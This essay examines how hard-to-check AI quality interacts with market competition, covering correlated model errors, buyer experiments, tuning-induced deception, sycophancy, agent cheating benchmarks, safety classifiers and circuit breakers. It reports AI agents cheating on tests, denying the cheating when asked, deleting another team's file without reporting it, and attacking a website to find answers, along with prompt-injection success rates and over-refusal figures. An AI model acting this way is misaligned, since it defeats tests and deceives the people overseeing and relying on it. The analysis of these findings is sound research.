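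Accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as graders overrate weaker models because they mark shared mistakes as correct.

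Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. By the same measure, panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so human errors overlap too, but less.

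Testing models in pairs can also understate the chance that they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs would predict. That was only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain. Models that all fail may also give different answers, and the user would see from the disagreement that something was wrong.

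AI models often agree on legal questions, even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a client without the answer key would not know which one to believe. Errors also overlap in forecasting, where users have to wait to learn whether a prediction was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

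These studies support the claim that AI checkers share blind spots, but they do not show that checking with AI is useless. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in total even if a larger share of those mistakes overlaps. The studies also cover only questions with known answers, since errors can't be counted without them, so their findings may not apply to the hardest settings. In most of the studies, models answered fixed questions or judged fixed claims, but Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges what another has written.

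### Where checking is cheap

The pressure to skip checks is weakest where a check costs almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein folding, where people can confirm a prediction without understanding how the AI found it. They also note that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short code, which users can judge in seconds. Faster feedback can make a large difference in their model. If the delay in the example were 5i instead of 10i, checking would cost 2.5i, and companies could afford to check everything their agents did.

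However, an easy check may cover only part of what matters. Running a program shows whether it produces the right output on the cases tested, but not whether an attacker can break into it. Companies may automate a task because one part of it is easy to check, and neglect the rest.

Some checks do not require anyone to know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If the model accepts both claims, it must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting such cases in its own unlabelled data would give a company a minimum estimate of how often two checkers fail together. The method misses consistent errors, such as accepting that 61 is larger and rejecting that it is smaller, so it reveals less about more consistent models.

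Provenance records can make part of the checking easier. A tamper-evident log can show which AI model did the work, what data and tools it used, and who approved the result. Catalini and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that buyers will pay more for work with such a record, which would give companies a reason to keep one. A good log would help an investigator find out why an agent deleted a customer's files, but even a complete record of how an agent chose a factory site would not show whether the site was good.

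An independent checker can spread the cost of one thorough test over thousands of customers, few of whom could afford it alone. Catalini and colleagues see a similar benefit in open-weight models, which outside researchers can test without relying on the developer's word, but accept that open release may also make the worst misuse more likely. Zhang and colleagues add that customers must be able to understand the result. A plain rating that a hospital manager can use may therefore do more for competition than a 200-page technical report. The checker also needs evidence that does not come from the same AI models, or it will miss the same errors they do.

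### When workers skip the checks together

A business that wants its staff to check AI output may be unable to make them do it. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) models a manager whose workers are supposed to vet a new technology before using it. Vetting takes effort that the manager cannot see. The manager can see who uses the technology and whose work later fails, and can threaten to replace those workers. Replacing a few is cheap, but each further replacement costs more because the manager runs out of suitable people nearby.

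The threat therefore works only while few enough workers have access to the technology. Beyond some threshold, they know that the manager could not realistically punish them all for a shared failure. Each then skips the vetting because the others do, even without a secret agreement. Even a worker who learns that the technology is flawed will use it, since it brings higher pay and no risk of punishment.

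Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce 1 unit without a new AI tool. The tool raises this to 1.2 if it is good and cuts it to zero if it is bad, and there is a 10% chance that it is bad. Vetting gives the right verdict 90% of the time. On average, a worker with access to the tool produces 1.152 units with vetting and 1.08 without. If the threat ensures vetting only when 50 or fewer workers have access, the firm can expect to produce 107.6 units when 50 have access. When 51 have access, nobody vets the tool, and expected output falls to about 104.1. A tool useful enough to be given to 51 workers therefore leaves the firm worse off than one given to 50, and if it is bad, all 51 workers produce nothing.

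Tenev applies the model to the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had widely adopted a formula for pricing bundles of mortgages, and they kept using it even though some practitioners were dissatisfied with it as early as 2006. A trader who relied on the industry's standard formula could expect not to be singled out if it failed. Tenev suggests that workers using generative AI may reason in the same way. A firm that has done well with AI-written code, which it can test quickly, may start using the same system to summarise complex legal documents before anyone has shown that it can do so reliably.

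The argument is purely theoretical, and Tenev noted in 2025 that generative AI had not yet caused a failure on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis. The argument assumes that workers receive their extra pay before the results are known, that they know how many others have the technology, and that they value their own diligence only as protection against dismissal. Many doctors and engineers would check their work without being threatened. The argument also assumes that the technology is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, which fits a flaw in a widely used AI model better than scattered errors.

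The manager could weaken the workers' safety in numbers by announcing that the most senior person in any group that fails will lose their job. That person would then vet the technology, which would leave the next most senior person at risk, and so on through the group. Paying workers for their results would also work if those results were known before the workers were paid. Where results take years, Tenev suggests paying in shares or reclaiming bonuses if the work later fails, though both require someone to notice the failure eventually.

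## What do experiments and market data show about competition and hard-to-check quality?

In Akerlof's model, buyers cannot tell good cars from lemons. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choosing between AI systems have the same trouble, and how much a label helps them.

In one experiment, 330 people recruited online each faced 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Few participants knew much about these subjects. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth a small cash bonus.

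Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Participants knew that the number of poor systems would stay the same, but not what it was. After each decision they learned whether the answer was right, but they then faced ten new systems, so they could not stick with one that had worked.

The groups also differed in what they could see:

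- No disclosure: only the systems' names.
- Partial disclosure: an accuracy score as well. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones.
- Full disclosure: the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together identified every poor system. Erlei and colleagues tried this only with nine poor systems.

The full-disclosure group had 30 people and the other six groups had 50 each. The table shows how often delegated decisions went to a poor system.

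| Poor systems out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | – |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | – |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

Without labels, people chose almost at random. When three systems were poor, each good system received about 9.7% of the delegated decisions and each poor one 10.7%. Spending money on reliability would not have gained a company any customers. With accuracy scores, each good system received 13.5% and each poor one 1.8%.

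People were also bad at judging when to delegate. Erlei and colleagues expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own, based on earlier studies. A system picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time if three of the ten were poor, but 22.5% if nine were. Someone with no labels should therefore delegate every decision in the first case and none in the second. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Despite feedback, their estimates of how many systems were poor did not improve significantly over the experiment.

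Accuracy scores had no significant effect on how much people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three poor systems, participants who saw the scores earned 36.4 more coins per ten decisions than those who did not, equivalent to about 1.2 more correct answers. With six poor systems, they earned 23.8 more. With nine, the gain of 8.0 coins was too small to distinguish from chance.

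Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to about three more correct answers. Participants could then see which system was good, but they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment. Delegating every decision to good systems would have earned them about 810. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI.

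Erlei and colleagues conclude that people given accuracy scores still chose poor systems too often, by 15 percentage points when six were poor and 55 points when nine were. This seems too harsh, because choosing at random among the high-scoring systems would have produced a poor choice 33% and 75% of the time, not far below the actual rates of 34.6% and 84.5% in the table. The main problem was the scores, because when nearly all the products on sale are poor, most of those with a good score are poor too.

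The experiment tested only buyers. Prices were fixed, and no company could improve its product or leave the market, so the results cannot show whether poor AI systems would drive out good ones. Participants had some advantages over real buyers, since every label was truthful and they learned immediately whether an answer was right. But they could not look at an answer before accepting it, and the poor systems did worse than a coin toss, which is rare in a real product.

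### Training AI to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to do better with simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured how the models' honesty changed. Moloch is a god associated in the Bible with child sacrifice, and some writers use the name for competition in which everyone gives up something they value in order to win.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
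|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even when they were instructed to stay truthful. A likely reason is that this kind of tuning reinforces whatever wins approval. If customers cannot check whether a blender is dishwasher-safe, a false claim that it is will persuade as many of them as a true one. A model that is free to make false claims also has more claims to choose from.

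These percentages are increases relative to the starting rate of deception, so they don't measure how common it was. If 1% of posts had contained disinformation at the start, a rise of 188.6% would bring the share to 2.9%.

Simulated audiences also leave out much of what deters sellers from lying. A real customer can return a disappointing blender, warn friends about it or sue. Real people may dislike a sales pitch that a simulated customer finds convincing. The results are therefore most relevant to credence goods, where real customers would not discover the lie either.

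Tuning a model to please an audience could make it less honest even at a company with no rivals. Competition makes the problem harder to fix, because a company that gives up deceptive marketing may lose sales to one that keeps using it. Telling a model to be truthful is one of the weakest safeguards. A developer could instead check each pitch against the facts about the product and train only on the honest ones, though it might lose part of the 6.3%.

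### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used. It also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

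Most of the evidence before the release was favourable. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

Some expert testers gave vaguer warnings that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company's release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts were used more to track progress.

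OpenAI released the update because users liked it, even though its testers were uneasy about it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

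OpenAI did not blame competition, and a monopolist could have made the same mistake. But companies compete for users' approval, and in this case users preferred the worse product. This problem differs from hidden quality because buyers would avoid a lemon if they could see its faults, while a user may see that an assistant always agrees and like it for that reason.

The quick reversal counts in the market's favour, since user feedback helped OpenAI see its mistake within days. However, this was an extreme case, and a model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in use much longer. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even if users liked the model in A/B tests.

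### Comparing products on sale in late 2026

Outside testers now measure some of the faults that users miss. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test puts AI agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

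The table shows eight of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. Some of the figures come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
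| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. A buyer cannot judge a model by its developer alone, since cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

The ranking also depends on which fault is measured. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. According to InternetUA, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these attacks best, with a 2.3% and 2.5% chance, respectively, that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. The chance was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

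Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can make a model look better to buyers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read the file that contained the answer. Cheating made some scores up to five times as high. A buyer who compared only the pass rates would have given the models credit for cheating, as would a developer who used them to choose which model to release.

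Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large improvement for a safeguard that takes almost no effort to add. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after at least one of the warnings.

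### What the differences prove about the market

Differences as wide as Gray Swan's suggest that buyers do little to punish cheating, although a bad product can also sell well in a healthy market. If buyers could see cheating and cared about it, a model that cheats in half its test runs should lose customers unless it improves or becomes much cheaper.

Suppose one agent cheats on half its jobs but costs $20 less per job than another agent that never cheats. One business checks all the work and repairs each failure for $30. Repairs average $15 per job, so the cheaper agent still saves it $5 per job. A second business doesn't check the work and loses $500 each time the agent cheats, or $250 per job on average. It buys the same agent because it doesn't know about the cheating. The two purchases look identical in market data, even though the second is a mistake and the first is not.

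Gray Swan's results cannot show which kind of buyer is more common. Agents may also cheat more in its scenarios than in everyday work. The tracker was only a few days old in early December 2026, so buyers had not yet had time to react.

Small differences would not have proved that the market was working either. Zhang and colleagues describe a quality trap in which both companies sell the less reliable model, so a tester would find no difference between them.

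The low rates at the top of the table are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, perhaps because their business customers demand reliable agents. But OpenAI may also have been responding to embarrassment or fear of regulation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July while looking for the answers to a test.

### Do buyers reward reliability?

Some of the best evidence that customers respond to quality comes from other industries. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which restaurants became cleaner and the better ones gained customers after hygiene grades became easy to see. Published ratings changed which health insurance plans people chose. In experiments, buyers paid considerably more for products whose quality a trusted third party had certified.

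Ratings can also backfire. Public report cards for healthcare led some providers to select healthier patients to improve their results. An AI developer could similarly train its model to score highly on a well-known safety test without making it safer elsewhere. Gray Swan tries to prevent this by keeping its test questions private.

Companies may publish evidence of quality without being forced to, through a process economists call unraveling. Suppose five companies sell agents that cheat on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of jobs, and each can prove its rate at no cost. The best company publishes its rate. Buyers then assume that any company that stays silent cheats at the average rate of the other four, which is 32.5%. The company at 10% does better by publishing too, which raises the average of the remaining three to 40%. The company at 20% then publishes, followed by the company at 40%, until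 only the worst is silent.

In practice, sellers often stop short of full disclosure. Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers can choose which facts to publish and hide bad news in complicated documents. AI developers have many measures to choose from, so OpenAI could advertise its models' low rate of cheating and Google its models' resistance to prompt injection, and buyers would learn little about either company's weaknesses.

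An independent tester that publishes every result makes this harder. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. In an interview reported by InternetUA, he argued that a business hosting an open-weight model for its own staff will want to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes. It worked with Nvidia on 12 new safety tests but still published the poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron model.

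Kolter, whose company sells AI security, is predicting what buyers want. The bank analysts who thought that delaying GPT-6.1 Astra could be good business for OpenAI were also making a prediction. Purchases would be stronger evidence. A researcher could check whether businesses pay more for agents that cheat less, whether their purchasing rules set a minimum standard, and whether developers lose contracts after an incident. If buyers care about cheating and lacked only the tracker's figures, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash should lose business after December 2026 unless their developers improve them or cut their prices.

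## How much can a safeguard or circuit breaker at one company achieve?

If one company's AI agents stopped cheating, its rivals' customers would be no safer. A safeguard's total effect depends on how well it works, how much of the market has it, and whether it stays switched on. When people are deliberately trying to cause harm, the effect also depends on where they go after the safeguard blocks them.

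For misuse, a simple formula combines all four. The total fall in harm is

m × u × b × (1 − d)

- m is the share of all harmful attempts that people make on systems with the safeguard.
- u is the share of those attempts that come while it is switched on.
- b is the share of these that it blocks.
- d is the share of blocked attempts that succeed on another system instead.

A developer can measure b on its own system. It cannot see what blocked users do next, so d is much harder to measure.

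### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. One such safeguard is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that look for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from its chat service, and that it needed about 23% more computing power.

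Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computing the filters need. In their final design, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity as it writes. This adds almost no computing, because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passes the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a separate AI model trained to recognise dangerous material. The system then combines the probe's score with the second model's score to determine whether to stop the answer.

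The table compares this design with three earlier ones. The last column counts the testers' techniques that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing used (first row = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
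| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, the testers found one serious weakness in the final design. They found two in the second design. With so few cases, the differences in the last column are uncertain, but the reduction in computation is much clearer. All the figures come from Anthropic's own staff.

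If a filter refuses 0.05% of queries, most of those refusals could still be mistakes. Suppose a service receives 100 million queries a day, and 1,000 of them seek help with such weapons. The filter would refuse 50,000 queries, at least 49,000 of them wrongly.

Hacking is harder to filter because the same request may come from an attacker or from someone protecting their own network. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained at Reflection AI to detect harmful use. When set to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test. A separate AI model that read the text caught 72.7%.

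The probe also avoids most of the delay of having a second model check every step of an agent's work. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics chip, the system produced 0.6% less text in the same time. Google has added similar probes to Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Alfano and colleagues used test data rather than live traffic, and chose harmless sessions that were hard to classify, so the probe should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. Few businesses would keep an agent that stopped one job in 20 for no reason. Any safeguard can be beaten, so determined attackers may still succeed even if attacks very rarely work in tests.

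The rate of wrongly refused requests varies a great deal, even among models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening a mixture of toxins and harmless biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. The difference on toxins could be chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, so a biologist who wanted to avoid refusals would have chosen the least protected model.

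Developers can give users a weaker answer instead of refusing a request. Anthropic runs automatic checks on every request to its Claude Fable models, and a request that fails may go to a less capable Opus model. For biology, Anthropic describes a trade-off between raising false alarms and missing dangerous requests. Users who trigger a false alarm still get an answer, but not from the model they chose.

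Safeguards can make a product look worse to buyers. Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The drop was much smaller on a test of longer tasks for agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to an older model, or 22.0% overall, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

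User complaints put pressure on a company to loosen its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for how it limited Fable 5's use in developing advanced AI. It had hidden the limits, and a spokesperson said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible, and warned of more false alarms while it refined them. A company with less money or fewer loyal customers might have switched them off. Cheap safeguards are more likely to survive such pressure, because a company in a price war has less reason to cut a safeguard that adds very little to computing costs than one that adds almost a quarter.

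### Where blocked users go

Someone who wants to cause harm can try another system if one blocks them. Suppose, for illustration, that people make 10,000 attempts to misuse AI, all of which would succeed without safeguards. One company receives 30% of the attempts and blocks 95% of those, or 2,850. If 80% of the blocked attempts then succeed elsewhere, 570 fail for good. Total harm falls by 5.7%, although the company can truthfully report that it blocks 95% of the attempts it receives.

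Suppose that the companies that receive 95% of the attempts all adopt the safeguard, and one supplier does not. The companies block 9,025 attempts, but 7,220 of these then succeed at the supplier without it. Total harm falls by only about 18%.

If the last supplier also adopts the safeguard, blocked users can still try a second company, but its safeguard will stop 95% of them, so total harm falls by about 91%. The last 5% of the market therefore has an effect on total harm far out of proportion to its size. The next table shows the fall in total harm for other rates of displacement.

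| Share of attempts covered | No blocked users go elsewhere | Half go elsewhere | 80% go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 14.3% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 45.1% | 18.1% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 91.2% |

A better filter at the company that receives 30% of attempts would hardly reduce total harm any further. If the filter blocked 99% of those attempts instead of 95%, total harm would fall by 5.9% instead of 5.7%. Cutting displacement from 80% to 60% would double the reduction from 5.7% to 11.4%, but the company has little control over displacement.

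The true rate at which blocked misuse moves to other companies must depend on who is attempting it. A teenager who tries to make an abusive image on a whim may give up after one refusal, while a criminal gang will probably try every supplier it can find. Safeguards at one company should therefore be more effective against casual misuse than against the people who could do the most damage.

Accidents to a company's own users differ from misuse because users don't seek out agents that cause accidents, such as deleting their files. If a company has 30% of all customers and prevents 95% of their accidents, the total number of accidents falls by 28.5%, assuming that customers of every company face the same risk. This effect is five times as large as in the misuse example, and it does not depend on what rivals do.

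This benefit shrinks if the safeguard drives customers to unguarded rivals. If a tenth of them leave, the safeguard still reduces total accidents by about 25.7%. A safeguard that refused a third of harmless requests could drive away far more than a tenth of customers.

A single company can also do a good deal by itself to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders. When OpenAI restricted its agents after they attacked Hugging Face, nobody had a reason to repeat the attack with another company's model. However, a company has less incentive to prevent accidents whose victims are not its customers.

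### How long a safeguard on closed models protects

In the misuse example, the unguarded system was as useful for causing harm as the others. If it is weaker, and only half the attempts that move to it succeed, then covering 95% of attempts cuts total harm by about 54% instead of 18%. The value of a safeguard on the best models therefore depends on how far behind the best unguarded model is.

Open-weight models are the hardest to guard. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor every user, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo its refusal training. Some developers hardly use these safeguards in the first place. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of hacking and biology tasks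 with potential for misuse, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag behind closed models by finding the day a public closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

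Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. The research group Epoch AI tracks both. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of four months for the first part of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

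In July 2026, AISI's hacking tests showed open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched.

The choice of test affects these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag. AISI's estimate may slightly overstate it, because its testers did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models.

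On most of these estimates, safeguards on closed models delay misusers' access to a given ability by three to seven months from the release of the first closed model that has it. After that, the safeguards no longer keep that ability from them, but still cover the newer abilities of the latest closed models. A promise by one company to stop development would lose its effect in a similar way if others carried on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese developers pressing ahead while some American companies slowed their releases over security risks.

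Claude Mythos Preview shows what defenders can do with a few months' head start. The model could attack software by itself, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards.

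Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found little protection. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By the end of October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described the model as widely available. The team used it much as a real attacker would and triggered no safeguards at any provider, including Z.ai.

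People who switch to an open-weight model may save money. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. But they give up some ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that these advances had made the dispute about who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. This goes too far if defenders use the delay that restricting access creates. A flaw fixed in May is of no use to an attacker in September. The delay helps less where defences take years to build, as with vaccines against a new disease.

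### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have long used automatic halts that cover only part of a market. On May 6, 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on this "flash crash" that September.

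The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, but other exchanges kept trading the same share at full speed. Sellers could avoid the slowdown by sending their orders to those exchanges, where there might be few buyers left, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

In a preliminary report that May, the regulators listed this mismatch among the possible causes of the crash. It was probably not the main one, because about 70% of the securities with the most extreme prices were exchange-traded funds, which the New York mechanism did not cover.

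A halt in Chicago worked much better. Much of the selling had begun in the E-Mini, a contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The exchange could do this alone because the E-Mini traded nowhere else. In the terms of the formula, the halt covered the whole market and no trading could move to another exchange.

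Many trading firms also had automatic pauses. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but that a market can run out of buyers when many firms withdraw at once. Each firm's pause protected that firm but made the crash worse for everyone else, which is a collective action problem.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trading-halt rule for the shares of the largest companies. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price can move.

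They also tightened the market-wide trading halts, which were introduced after the 1987 crash and had not gone off in 2010 because the fall was too small. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt went off four times in March 2020. An industry working group reviewed those halts in 2021 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm.

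However, a trading halt can hasten the selling it is supposed to prevent, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors who expect trading to stop may sell immediately while they still can, and if enough of them do this, they trigger the halt.

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole share market in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index hit both limits on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule. On January 7 it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a couple of minutes.

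The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker that evening. It said the mechanism was not the main cause of the falls but had produced a magnet effect and was doing more harm than good. The two limits were probably too close together, at two percentage points apart compared with six for the first two American limits. After the first halt, investors knew that a further two-point fall would lock them in until the next day.

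### Halts for markets of AI agents

In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that AI agents should trade with one another inside a controlled "sandbox economy", with circuit breakers to stop failures from spreading. The agents might, for example, buy freight or computing power for the businesses that own them. The experience of stock exchanges suggests that the hard part would be deciding who sets the threshold for triggering a circuit breaker, who must obey it and who pays for false alarms.

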